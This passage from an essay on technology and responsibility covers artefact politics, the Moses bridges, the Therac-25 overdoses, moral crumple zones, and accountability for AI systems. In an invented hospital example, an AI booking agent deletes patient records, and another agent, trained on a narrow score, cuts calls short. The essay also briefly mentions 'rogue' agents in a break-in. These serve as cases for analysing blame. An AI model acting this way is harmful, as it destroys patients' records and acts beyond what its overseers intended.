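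The philosophical article *The Public Thing* explores a redefinition of the social along Latour's lines and warns of losing the foundation for believing in the absolute value and dignity of human beings. Designers have a more practical reason to be cautious about calling a door closer a moral agent. A door closer can cause a bruised arm, but it cannot be obliged to explain itself or try to do better. Whoever fitted a spring too strong for an old woman to push against is still responsible for how the door shuts, even after delegating the task of shutting it to the device.

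### The bicycle and its riders

Akrich and Winner begin with what designers put into an object. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, begin with the groups of people who have a use for it or an opinion about it. Their main example is the history of the bicycle. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s as a chance to show off, because it was fast and difficult to mount, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. These groups disagreed about what it was for, and so about whether it worked.

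The air-filled tyre had a similar history. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, so they saw no need for the tyre, and other people thought it ugly. Then riders who used it began to win races, and people accepted it as a way to go faster rather than as a cure for vibration.

Pinch and Bijker concluded that an artefact has no single meaning until the groups that matter stop arguing about it. Until then it has what they called *interpretive flexibility*, meaning different groups can reasonably see different things in it. If they are right, the designer's intention does very little to determine what an artefact means, and nobody can infer a machine's politics from its shape. This is a serious problem for Winner, because a bridge that he saw as a barrier might be landscaping to the man who built it and a cheap way over a road to the county.

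### The dispute over the bridges

The sociologist Bernward Joerges checked Winner's main example. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story of Moses's motive rested on two conversations that Caro reported decades after the event. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving, bought a yardstick at a shop and measured one at eleven feet. Joerges knew of no earlier source, and he had several reasons for doubting the story:

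- Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries. The rule went back to horse-drawn traffic, and Joerges found only one exception, a road to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon.
- People could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads, and the island had had a railway since 1877.
- Raising the bridges would have cost a great deal, for the sake of vehicles that could not legally use the road.

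Joerges also quotes a 1951 report in which Moses said that an 80-cent fare was keeping low-income families away from the beaches. The story had spread by 1998, when a search of journals alone found 151 citations of Winner's essay and the book that reprinted it. Some writers had wrongly described Moses as an architect and his parkways as the only roads to the beach.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999) objected to Joerges's method as well as Winner's in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue of the journal. They compared the bridge story to an urban legend, which people keep telling and changing no matter how often someone corrects it. They argued that more research would not establish what Moses really intended. They held that technology both does and does not have politics, and that scholars should study this ambivalence instead of trying to resolve it.

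In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) replied that he had never offered his own version as the definitive one. His main objection to Winner was theoretical. He thought that any artefact has power only through the rules and rights that surround it. On this view, the ban, rather than the bridges, kept buses off the parkways.

Woolgar and Cooper gave up too early, because anyone can check the height of a bridge. The historian Thomas Campanella later recorded the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period and compared them with the 20 original ones on Moses's Southern State Parkway. Moses's were substantially lower, according to a fact-check quoted in Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. If Joerges is right that parkways everywhere excluded buses, the ban cannot explain why Moses's bridges were lower. Low bridges are also harder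 to undo than a ban, since officials can repeal a rule quickly but would have to rebuild two hundred bridges. This makes Shapiro's account more believable, though it doesn't prove that Moses was thinking about race.

Joerges is still more convincing about the bridges' effects. While the ban was in force, the bridges kept hardly anyone from the beach who could otherwise have gone by bus. Moses may well have wanted the bridges to exclude people, but the fare and his veto of the railway probably did more to keep them away.

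Winner's essay contains a better-documented case. In the mid-1880s, Cyrus McCormick II added moulding machines to his Chicago factory at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings than his skilled workers had, and at a higher cost. McCormick wanted to get rid of the men who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. The intention and the effect are both fairly clear. However, the design mattered only because it let unskilled men do the work, and it was McCormick's decision to buy the machines that broke the union.

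### The people nobody consulted

Winner replied to the sociologists of technology in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993). He complained that they studied the groups whose opinions shaped a technology and neglected the people who had no say in it but might bear most of its consequences. He also thought it frivolous to debate how many meanings a machine could have when technology was becoming more dangerous.

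The complaint about missing groups is a good one. A historian who studied the tomato harvester as Pinch and Bijker studied the bicycle would list the university's engineers, the machine's manufacturers, the large growers and the canneries. These groups probably argued at length over what the machine should do. The pickers would hardly appear, because nobody had consulted them, and the historian might conclude that the disagreement had ended even though the people who lost their jobs had never been part of it.

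Later critics took up the point. *The Social Construction of Technology* notes that the original approach largely overlooked the rules under which groups deal with each other and the reasons some have more power. It adds that Pinch and Bijker acknowledged this kind of criticism and contributed to it themselves. Their account of the bicycle can still hold despite this criticism. It includes women who could not safely ride the high-wheeled bicycle, and whose objections eventually counted, perhaps because they might buy a bicycle, whereas farmworkers were not going to buy a harvester.

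### Whether a designer must intend the harm

Moses may have intended his bridges to exclude people, but they kept few people out. With the harvester, 32,000 jobs disappeared, although its inventors intended no harm. If designers were responsible only for what they intended, Moses would bear more responsibility than the university, even though the harvester affected far more people.

Intention matters for blame. Someone who lowers a bridge to keep poor families off a beach deserves blame for trying, even if the attempt fails. But people can also deserve blame for carelessness, as Thiokol's managers did, and a duty to prevent harm does not depend on a wish to cause it. Winner's example of unintended harm is the buses, pavements and buildings that disabled Americans could not use before the campaigns of the 1970s. Hardly any architect had wanted to keep disabled people out, but architects had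 assumed that visitors could climb stairs. Once disabled people had pointed this out, justice required a remedy.

A designer's responsibility for an unintended effect should depend on whether the designer could have foreseen it and could reasonably have done something about it. The first engineers to work on the harvester may not have known how many farms would close. But a machine that costs more than $50,000 is obviously not for a small farm, and the engineers who later improved it could see the earlier model's effects. An engineer could perhaps have designed a smaller machine, but only the university could decide to spend part of its budget on research for small farms or on helping the pickers find other work. The people who choose which projects to fund therefore bear more responsibility than the engineer who makes one of them work.

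The university was right that almost any useful invention takes away someone's livelihood. That is a good reason not to ban such research, but a public university should still ask who will gain and who will lose.

### Designing with values in mind

*Value sensitive design* is an approach that treats human values as part of a designer's job from the start, when changes are still cheap. For the hospital booking agent described earlier, the work might go like this:

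1. The designers list everyone the agent will affect, including people who will never speak to it, such as the clerks it replaces and patients too ill to telephone.
2. They interview these people and watch how they book appointments now. Patients may care about privacy, clerks about their jobs, and managers about cost.
3. They turn each concern into a feature of the design. Privacy might mean that the agent never says a diagnosis aloud, and a concern for the very ill might mean that a relative can book for them.
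4. They try the result with the same people and change what doesn't work.

This procedure would probably have caught the stiff door closer and the non-standard plug, because nobody had a strong interest in keeping those mistakes. It is much less useful when people want incompatible things. The clerks want to keep their jobs, and the hospital is buying the agent partly to save their wages. The list in step 1 doesn't determine whose values should prevail, and in practice the hospital's usually do, because it pays the designers. Consulting Californian pickers in 1950 would have revealed the conflict over the harvester but not settled it.

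Defenders can fairly answer that no design method could settle such a conflict, and that it is still better to bring it into the open before anyone builds the machine. But a company that interviews its clerks and then dismisses them can also claim to have taken their values into account, so the interviews could protect the company more than the clerks.

### Reading an AI model's rules as a script

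AI developers also imagine their users, and they write down more of what they imagine than the makers of door closers do. Their assumptions enter a model through its training goals, the people who rate its answers, and written rules of conduct.

Whoever defines the scores used in training decides what counts as good behaviour. Suppose a developer scores the booking agent by the number of appointments it makes in an hour. The agent will score highest by keeping calls short. Short calls suit a caller who hears clearly and has her diary open, but a man who is hard of hearing may give up without an appointment. Nobody at the company wanted to exclude him, just as the architects didn't want to exclude people in wheelchairs, but the developer could have found the problem by checking which callers hang up.

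Training a model on human ratings can turn a difference of opinion into a fixed rule without anyone deciding to. Suppose 70 of 100 raters think a model should reassure a worried patient and 30 think it should be blunt. If the developer trains the model to give the answer that most raters prefer, it will reassure nearly every patient, not just 70% of them. The raters may also not resemble the hospital's patients. The developer chose whom to hire, what to ask them and how to combine their answers, so it cannot treat the result as the public's opinion.

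Written rules are the easiest to examine. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec about how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Any set of rules for a model that other companies build into their products has to deal with a question of authority, because the company that pays for the model and the person who talks to it may want different things. An invented rule for the booking agent shows how much a single sentence can assume:

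> Follow the hospital's instructions, even if the caller objects, unless the caller may be in danger.

The user in this script is a caller whose objections normally change nothing, and who can describe his symptoms well enough for the agent to recognise an emergency. A frightened or confused caller may be unable to do that. The hospital has authority over the caller, and the developer has authority over the hospital, because the developer wrote the exception. If the last words were "unless the caller has a good reason", the agent would have to judge the reason, and the hospital would lose some of its control. Neither wording is neutral, and a patient and the hospital's finance director would probably prefer different ones.

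A model can fail to follow its written rules, whereas a low bridge stops every bus that is too tall. Nobody can confirm that a model follows its rules just by reading them. To apply Akrich's method to a model, a researcher would have to compare the published rules with what the model does when callers are confused, angry or in a hurry. Users also find purposes that the developer did not plan, as the cyclists did. For example, some patients may ring the booking agent at night because they are lonely.

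Winner's argument about plutonium also has a parallel in AI. If a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer has a reason to guard it closely, vet its own staff and monitor what customers ask. Powerful AI may therefore suit an arrangement in which a few companies have a great deal of control over how other people use it. It is less clear that AI requires this arrangement, since a developer can give up that control by publishing the model's weights.

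Winner's point that early choices become fixed applies only partly to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Moses could not easily have raised his bridges later, but a developer can revise its rules and retrain the model within months. This makes it easier to correct a bad assumption about users. It also makes a hospital that has built its booking system around the model dependent on decisions the developer has yet to make, in which the hospital's patients and clerks have no say.

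## The view that responsibility is spread until no one holds it

When a technology harms people who had no say in its design, everyone who helped make it may be able to blame somebody else. Ulrich Beck thought industrial societies had made this normal, and he called it *organised irresponsibility*. In his view the fault lay in the rules themselves rather than in lawless institutions, because legislators and courts had made the rules for harms with a single, traceable cause.

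### Hazards with too many causes

One of Beck's examples was a lead crystal factory in the Bavarian town of Altenstadt. Flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, and residents suffered from rashes, nausea and headaches. White dust was visibly coming out of the factory's chimneys, yet the judge offered to drop the charges in return for a fine of 10,000 marks. Three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, which helped the factory's case. Beck concluded that the more polluters there were, the less each of them had to answer for.

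A rule of proof can leave no one held responsible for a harm. In a hypothetical case, four identical factories surround a town, and dust from one of them makes a woman ill. To win damages, she must show that a particular factory probably caused her illness, which means a chance of more than 50%. The chance for each factory is 25%, so she loses all four cases, even though everyone agrees that one of the four made her ill. The rule works well for accidents such as a lorry hitting a cyclist, where usually only one lorry could have caused the injury.

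Beck called such rules "relations of definition". They determine what counts as proof, who has to provide it and who pays compensation. He wanted companies to carry more of the burden of proof.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Risk: A Sociological Theory* (1991), asked why the two sides in such disputes so rarely agree. He distinguished *risk* from *danger*. A possible loss is a risk to the people whose decision might cause it, and a danger to the people it might reach from outside. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend takes a risk and puts the family in the oncoming car in danger. A company that releases an AI model can likewise weigh a possible failure against the income it expects, and can say afterwards that the gamble was reasonable. If Luhmann is right, better figures won't end its dispute with a patient whose records the model deletes, because the patient objects to having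 had no part in the decision. He meant the distinction as a description, so it does not settle who ought to pay.

Critics of Beck, including the British sociologist Gabe Mythen, complain that he generalised from a few dramatic hazards and seldom tested his claims. Organised irresponsibility is hard to test because a case in which nobody answers for a harm seems to confirm it, and a defender can dismiss as an exception any case in which somebody does.

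Courts have also changed the rules that Beck complained about. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California considered the case of women who had fallen ill because their mothers took the drug DES in pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so the court allowed them to sue the main manufacturers and recover from each in proportion to its market share. Under that rule, each of the four factories would pay a quarter of the woman's damages. Beck was therefore right about how responsibility can disappear, but it does not have to. Whether it does in a particular case depends on what each person did, knew and could have done.

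### When an individual is still responsible

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson applied those questions to large organisations. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Thompson rejected two common solutions. The first is for the person at the top to take all the responsibility, but he usually suffers little for it, and the search for whoever made the mistake stops. The second is to hold only the organisation responsible, but then an official who protested is as guilty as the one who ignored her.

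Thompson kept the ordinary tests for individuals. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these tests is largely a matter of deciding which excuses to accept. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains how he would treat three of the excuses below. His treatment of "It wasn't my job" comes from Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the 1980 article.

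- *"Someone else would have done it."* This is often true in an organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each replacement in turn, until nobody is responsible. Suppose a company needs one signature to release a product and two managers sign. Neither signature was necessary. Thompson counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other sufficient act, so both managers are causes.
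- *"It wasn't my job."* This works only if the job really was remote from the decision. An adviser with enough influence may share responsibility for a decision that somebody else made.
- *"I didn't know."* This fails if the ignorance was deliberate or negligent. An executive need not have foreseen a particular mistake. It is enough that he should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because he was rewarding a drilling crew for finishing quickly.
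- *"I had no choice."* Officials who say this usually mean that they disliked all their options. Perhaps regulators had to allow oil companies to drill in deep water, but they could still have insisted on more spending on safety.

The notes also include a better version of the first excuse, that someone *worse* would have done it. The example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep a more willing man out of it. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its promise to pause, saying that less careful developers would set the pace if it paused. Anyone who stays for this reason needs evidence that the rival is worse and that staying makes a difference.

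Thompson also advises describing the outcome precisely. No individual caused all the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Even so, he thinks that after an investigator has given everyone a fair share of blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm.

The philosopher Philip Pettit went further and claimed that a group can be responsible for an outcome even when none of its members is. In an invented example of how this might happen, three managers vote on three questions about a new model, and the company's rule is to release it if a majority answers yes to each question.

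| | Did it pass the tests? | Do the safeguards work? | Are customers ready? | Would this manager release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Manager B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Manager C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company releases it |

Every manager thinks the company should wait, yet the company goes ahead with the release. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that philosophers are too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility in cases like this. The committee example supports that argument, because any of the managers could have noticed the result and asked for a vote on the release itself, and somebody chose a rule that could produce that result.

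Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for rules like this one. He wants organisations to appoint overseers who watch for faults in how the organisation works and correct them or recommend changes. If an overseer neglects this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when a later disaster has many causes. Overseers must be independent and also know the organisation well. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with colleagues.

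Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, wants investigators to keep naming individuals. He complains that the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming anyone, fell back on passive phrases in its report, such as "information was not shared". A reader who wanted to prevent a repetition could not tell whose job to change.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

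In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem of many hands to computers, describing it as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating software bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and allowing companies to own software without being liable for what it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits these barriers. A series of radiation accidents in the 1980s shows how much each barrier explains.

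The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times stronger than electron treatment did, and a turntable had to move a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous overdose. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the machine massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987.

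The manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Its previous model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam when something was out of place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but its interlocks kept the error from injuring anyone.

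A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, with little documentation, and left AECL in 1986. When lawyers later questioned AECL's employees, none could describe the programmer's training or experience. But other people had decided to remove the interlocks, and still others had approved a safety analysis in 1983 that left out programming errors. The analysis gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 1 in 100 billion, with no justification for the number.

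The hospitals had little chance of working out what was wrong. The machine stopped often, sometimes displaying only the word "malfunction" and a number, and operators could restart it by pressing one key. One operator had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician, "You burned me," and the technician replied that this could not have happened. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment.

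AECL heard about the injuries but kept denying that its machine could have caused them:

- **July 1985:** After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
- **November 1985:** The Canadian regulator asked for additional interlocks and changes to the software. AECL had still not complied when the next spring's accidents happened.
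- **February 1986:** AECL told a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents.
- **March 1986:** It gave the same answer to a hospital in Tyler, Texas, and suggested an electrical fault. The hospital found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the machine overdosed another patient.

Both Tyler patients died, and several people at AECL were responsible by Thompson's tests. Whoever approved the February letter could have found the Hamilton accident in the company's own files, so ignorance is no excuse. The programmer helped cause the deaths, but all programmers make mistakes, and managers had decided to let this kind of mistake reach a patient.

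Leveson and Turner agree that complex software will always have another bug. This is a reason to install interlocks, though companies sometimes use it as an excuse. A manager who knows that errors will remain has a duty to make sure that no single error can kill anyone. Leveson and Turner also object to earlier accounts that blamed a software error and looked no further. Their objection also applies to newer ways of blaming the computer. An article republished by AIhub points out that when a company blames a failure on an AI system's "autonomous nature", people stop examining the decisions about training and permissions that made the failure possible.

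Ownership without liability fits the case least well, because patients could sue, and the Marietta woman obtained a settlement. But another lawsuit settled before lawyers could question the programmer, and Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices* (1995), adds that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The lawsuits got money for some victims but told the public little about the accidents.

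Beck's idea explains the effect of the reporting rules, which Thompson's tests miss. American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries to the regulator. Each hospital saw one or two strange burns, and only AECL was in a position to connect them. Eventually the hospitals' physicists compared notes and forced the company to act. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

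In "Computer-Related Accidental Death" (1994), Donald MacKenzie estimated that computer-related accidents had killed about 1,100 people worldwide by the end of 1992, with a margin of 1,000 either way. Software errors accounted for about 30 deaths, or 3%. Two of these were Therac-25 patients, and 28 were American soldiers killed by an Iraqi missile in 1991 after an error in a Patriot battery's software. Physical faults in computers caused about 4%. He attributed more than 90% to the interaction between people and computers, which often involved a confusing display or poor organisation as well as a mistake by the user.

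The count is rough because it relies on reported accidents, and a few air disasters make up most of the total. But if the pattern is even approximately right, a designer who only removes bugs will prevent few deaths, and there will usually be someone close to the computer whom others can blame.

### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident with an automated system, the human operator takes the blame, even if he or she had little control over the system, and so protects the system's reputation. She calls the operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

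MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) describes one of her cases, Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disengaged, returning control to pilots who had mostly been monitoring it. One pilot pushed the nose down while another pulled it up, and the controls did not show either pilot what the other was doing. The aircraft climbed at such a steep angle that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped giving warnings. Investigators blamed both the system's design and the pilots' training, but much of the press blamed only the pilots.

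In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. The judges thought both companies had been negligent, but they were not certain that the negligence had caused the crash. The judgment illustrates Beck's point about proof. Prosecutors appealed, and another court reheard the case in late 2025.

A later accident is a harder test of Elish's argument. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to take over if the car made a mistake, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators called her distraction the probable cause. They also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency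 braking for whenever the computer was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had a brake pedal and one main task, which she was not doing. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never requires them to act, and Uber should have known this when it removed the second person. By Thompson's tests both were responsible, but only Vasquez was prosecuted. Elish selected accidents that illustrate the pattern, so her cases cannot show how often it happens. It did not happen with the Therac-25, where AECL suspected switches and wiring and largely did not blame the operators.

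Organisations that use AI agents could create many crumple zones by asking an employee to approve what the agent does. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes such review as the favoured way to keep up the appearance of responsibility, because producing another AI output costs almost nothing while checking it properly takes human attention. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in an eight-hour day and one clerk has to approve them all, the clerk has just under three seconds for each. A manager who sets up the job this way can foresee that the clerk will miss mistakes, and should share the blame for them.

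### Responsibility along a supply chain

The clerk, the hospital and the developer may also work under contracts with companies that have never dealt with one another. In 2023 the British academics Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined how this affects accountability. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they argue that older software had many makers but reached the customer as a single product. In an AI supply chain, data passes between systems that different companies control, and the route can change with each request. A camera service may detect a face, send it to another company's service for identification, and pass the name to a third company's alarm. If the identification service is biased, the bias affects every customer, and a bank that uses the service may not know where the problem began.

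Cobbe and her colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the limit of what a company in the chain can foresee. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict its every use. The hospital can see how its own patients use the model but can't redesign it. Large providers also write standard contracts that customers must accept or refuse as a whole. The provider disclaims responsibility for what happens but keeps the right to change or withdraw the service at will, which is a new form of what Nissenbaum calls ownership without liability.

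However, developers partly choose how much they know about and control the use of their technology. They can ask what a customer intends to do, refuse dangerous uses, and look for complaints afterwards. A provider that keeps the right to withdraw a service at will also has a form of control, so it has less reason to say that it could not have prevented later harm.

Cobbe and her colleagues want each company in the chain to be responsible according to how much it affected the outcome, but admit that working this out needs more research. Gilbert + Tobin add that it would be hard to replace standard contracts with separate negotiations when the chain keeps changing. The division of labour also affects how engineers see their duties. Engineers interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* often thought that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer.

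### Whether learning machines leave a gap

Some philosophers think that AI creates a more basic problem, which would remain even if every contract were fair and every record public. Andreas Matthias named it in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine acts on patterns that it has drawn from experience, and no programmer wrote them.
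3. Its manufacturer and its operator therefore cannot fully predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of the harm it causes, nobody is responsible.

The second step partly fits current AI models. Nobody can predict a model's future behaviour from its numbers, but those numbers usually don't change while customers use it, because developers finish training before release. The first step is weaker. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage open cannot predict whom the tiger will attack or control it once it is out, but he is still responsible because he controlled the door and knew that tigers attack people. Thompson's treatment of ignorance leads to the same answer. If a manager lets a booking agent delete records, knowing that such agents sometimes make serious mistakes, the manager is responsible even without knowing which patient's file it will destroy.

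Matthias is more persuasive about failures of a kind that nobody could reasonably have imagined, such as Downer's epistemic accidents. Perhaps nobody is to blame for them, although somebody may still owe compensation.

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, object to using the problem of many hands as a reason to overlook the people who build AI. They argue that developers are central to the AI business but that employers and the public hardly treat them as moral agents, and that this is unjustifiable. Drawing on existing studies, they find that developers feel responsible for more than their assigned role. But developers lack a professional community that could examine their choices, and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their views. These findings complicate the charge that developers are making excuses, because an engineer whose objections can be ignored has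 less control than the word "excuse" implies. The employer also bears more responsibility for arranging the work this way.

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, denies the gap by a different route. His 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* summarises, divides an AI system's life into five layers of human choice. The hospital agent that deleted patient records might look like this:

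| Layer | A decision that contributed | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | To score the agent by appointments made per hour | The developer's managers |
| Training | To use data with few examples of an agent checking before it deletes | A researcher |
| Deployment | To let the agent delete records, and to skip the trial period | A contractor and a hospital manager |
| Use | To tell the agent to tidy up duplicate entries | A clerk |
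| Care after release | To ignore two complaints about missing records | The hospital's computer staff |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused harm that the person could have foreseen, and how to divide responsibility under the applicable law. Being listed in the table does not make anyone liable. The clerk gave an ordinary instruction and probably owes nothing, whereas the contractor could easily have withheld permission to delete. Hilbert does not claim that a court could calculate exact percentages.

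The table is easy to fill in for an invented hospital, but Hilbert admits that in a real case it may be hard to separate the contributions of several companies or to get evidence from inside an opaque system. Later changes may remove safeguards the first developer installed, and a lawsuit can take years while the system keeps running. So he accepts much of what Beck said about proof, but he denies that nobody is responsible.

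His remedies also resemble Beck's. When foreseeable harm occurs, Hilbert would let courts presume that the company was careless unless it can show adequate care, for instance with records of its safety tests. He also points to Superfund, the American hazardous-waste cleanup law, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole bill if nobody can divide the harm. In the invented town, that rule would let the sick woman collect full damages from one factory, which would then have to recover the other three factories' shares from them. The rule would be hard on a small contractor who had to pay for a large developer's mistake, but companies in a supply chain can find out what each of them did more easily than a patient can.

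It is hard to hold anyone responsible for a technology if nobody can identify its owner. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who compare AI systems with animals in medieval English law, under which owners were responsible for their dogs but nobody was responsible for wolves. New York City's business chatbot, which wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, was a dog in this sense because the city ran it and could correct it. A wolf would be a dangerous agent that no person or company controls any longer. Some people also apply this description to the "rogue" agents in the Hugging Face break-in, though that use is more disputable.

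They want regulators to keep ownerless agents away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock suggests digital tags that would identify an agent's owner and permissions. For agents that nobody can trace, he suggests legal liability like a corporation's, backed by industry insurance or public compensation funds. The backing is important because a corporation usually has assets to pay damages, but an agent has only what somebody gives it or what it earns. Without insurance or a fund, making the agent liable would mostly protect whoever released it.

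## The view that societies choose which risks to fear

Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky thought people often have a culprit in mind when they decide what to fear, well before a harm happens and courts and inquiries look for someone to blame. Their book *Risk and Culture* (1982) starts from the fact that there are more dangers than anyone can know about. Nobody can calculate the total, but people have to act as if they could. Each society therefore worries about some dangers and neglects the rest, and the book tries to explain the choice.

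Douglas had done fieldwork among the Lele, who live in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and pneumonia, but they worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis. They attributed these to wrongdoing and often blamed a powerful elder. Lightning did kill people, but fear of it also gave villagers a way to hold an elder accountable.

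Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that modern Americans do the same. To explain why concern about pollution had spread so suddenly in the United States, they argued that environmental groups, which people can leave whenever they like, hold their members together by warning of a corrupt outside world run by big business and big government. Many environmentalists took this as an insult. But the general theory does not depend on this explanation, and a reviewer at the time described the two as separable.

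### Four outlooks

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. *Group* is how closely people's lives are tied to a collective, and *grid* is how far rank and rules determine what each person may do. Together they give four outlooks. The anthropologist Michael Thompson and two co-authors later matched each outlook with a belief about nature, as the geographer John Adams explains in a 2016 chapter also titled *Risk and Culture*. The last column below applies the scheme to an invented case in which a company wants to release an AI model that finds security flaws in other people's software.

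| Outlook | Group and grid | Nature is | On releasing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individualist** | Weak group, low grid | Forgiving, like a ball resting at the bottom of a cup | Release it. Software makers will buy it and fix their flaws sooner |
| **Egalitarian** | Strong group, low grid | Fragile, like a ball balanced on an upturned cup | Wait until the company proves it is safe. The owners get the profit and the public gets the danger |
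| **Hierarchist** | Strong group, high grid | Manageable within limits | Let qualified experts test it and license it to approved users |
| **Fatalist** | Weak group, high grid | Unpredictable | They will release it whatever anyone says |

Adams finds the same types of people in the debate that led Britain to make seat belts compulsory in 1983. Hierarchists proposed the law. Individualists replied that people should be free to take risks that endanger nobody else. Egalitarians showed little interest until someone pointed out that drivers who feel safer may drive less carefully and hit more cyclists and pedestrians, who would be innocent victims.

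### How well outlook predicts fear

In the early 1990s Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, wrote a questionnaire to measure the outlooks, and other researchers tried it in several countries, with poor results. *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 1998) reported that in mainly European studies, outlook explained only about 5% of the variance between people in perceived risk. *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France* (Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris, 1998), a survey of 1,022 people, found 6% at most.

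Sjöberg thought the questions might work better in the country where Dake wrote them, so he gave them to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. Outlook explained 3.4% of the variance in how they rated 51 technological and environmental risks, and 9.3% for a list of worries about society. It best predicted worries about poverty, racial injustice and civil liberties, which have little to do with technology. Sjöberg concluded that the theory "simply is wrong".

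Explaining 5% of the variance is a small effect, but it is easy to underrate. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Suppose half the people in a town are egalitarians and half of all residents fear the local power plant. With that correlation, 61% of the egalitarians would fear the plant, compared with 39% of everyone else. A campaigner would find this difference useful, but anyone who guessed whether residents feared the plant from their outlook would be wrong nearly four times in ten.

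Sjöberg could explain almost half of the variance in risk ratings with other variables, mostly how highly a person rated all the other risks on the list. This predicts the ratings well but explains little, because it shows only that people who worry about some risks tend to worry about others. It also doesn't explain why one person fears nuclear waste and another fears crime, which is what Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to know. Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) examined this question in *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, using a survey of 129 residents of Norwich, England. The correlations were again very low, but each outlook was associated with concern about different kinds of risk, in roughly the pattern the theory predicts. Only 32% of the residents clearly fitted one outlook, and the rest held several at once or none.

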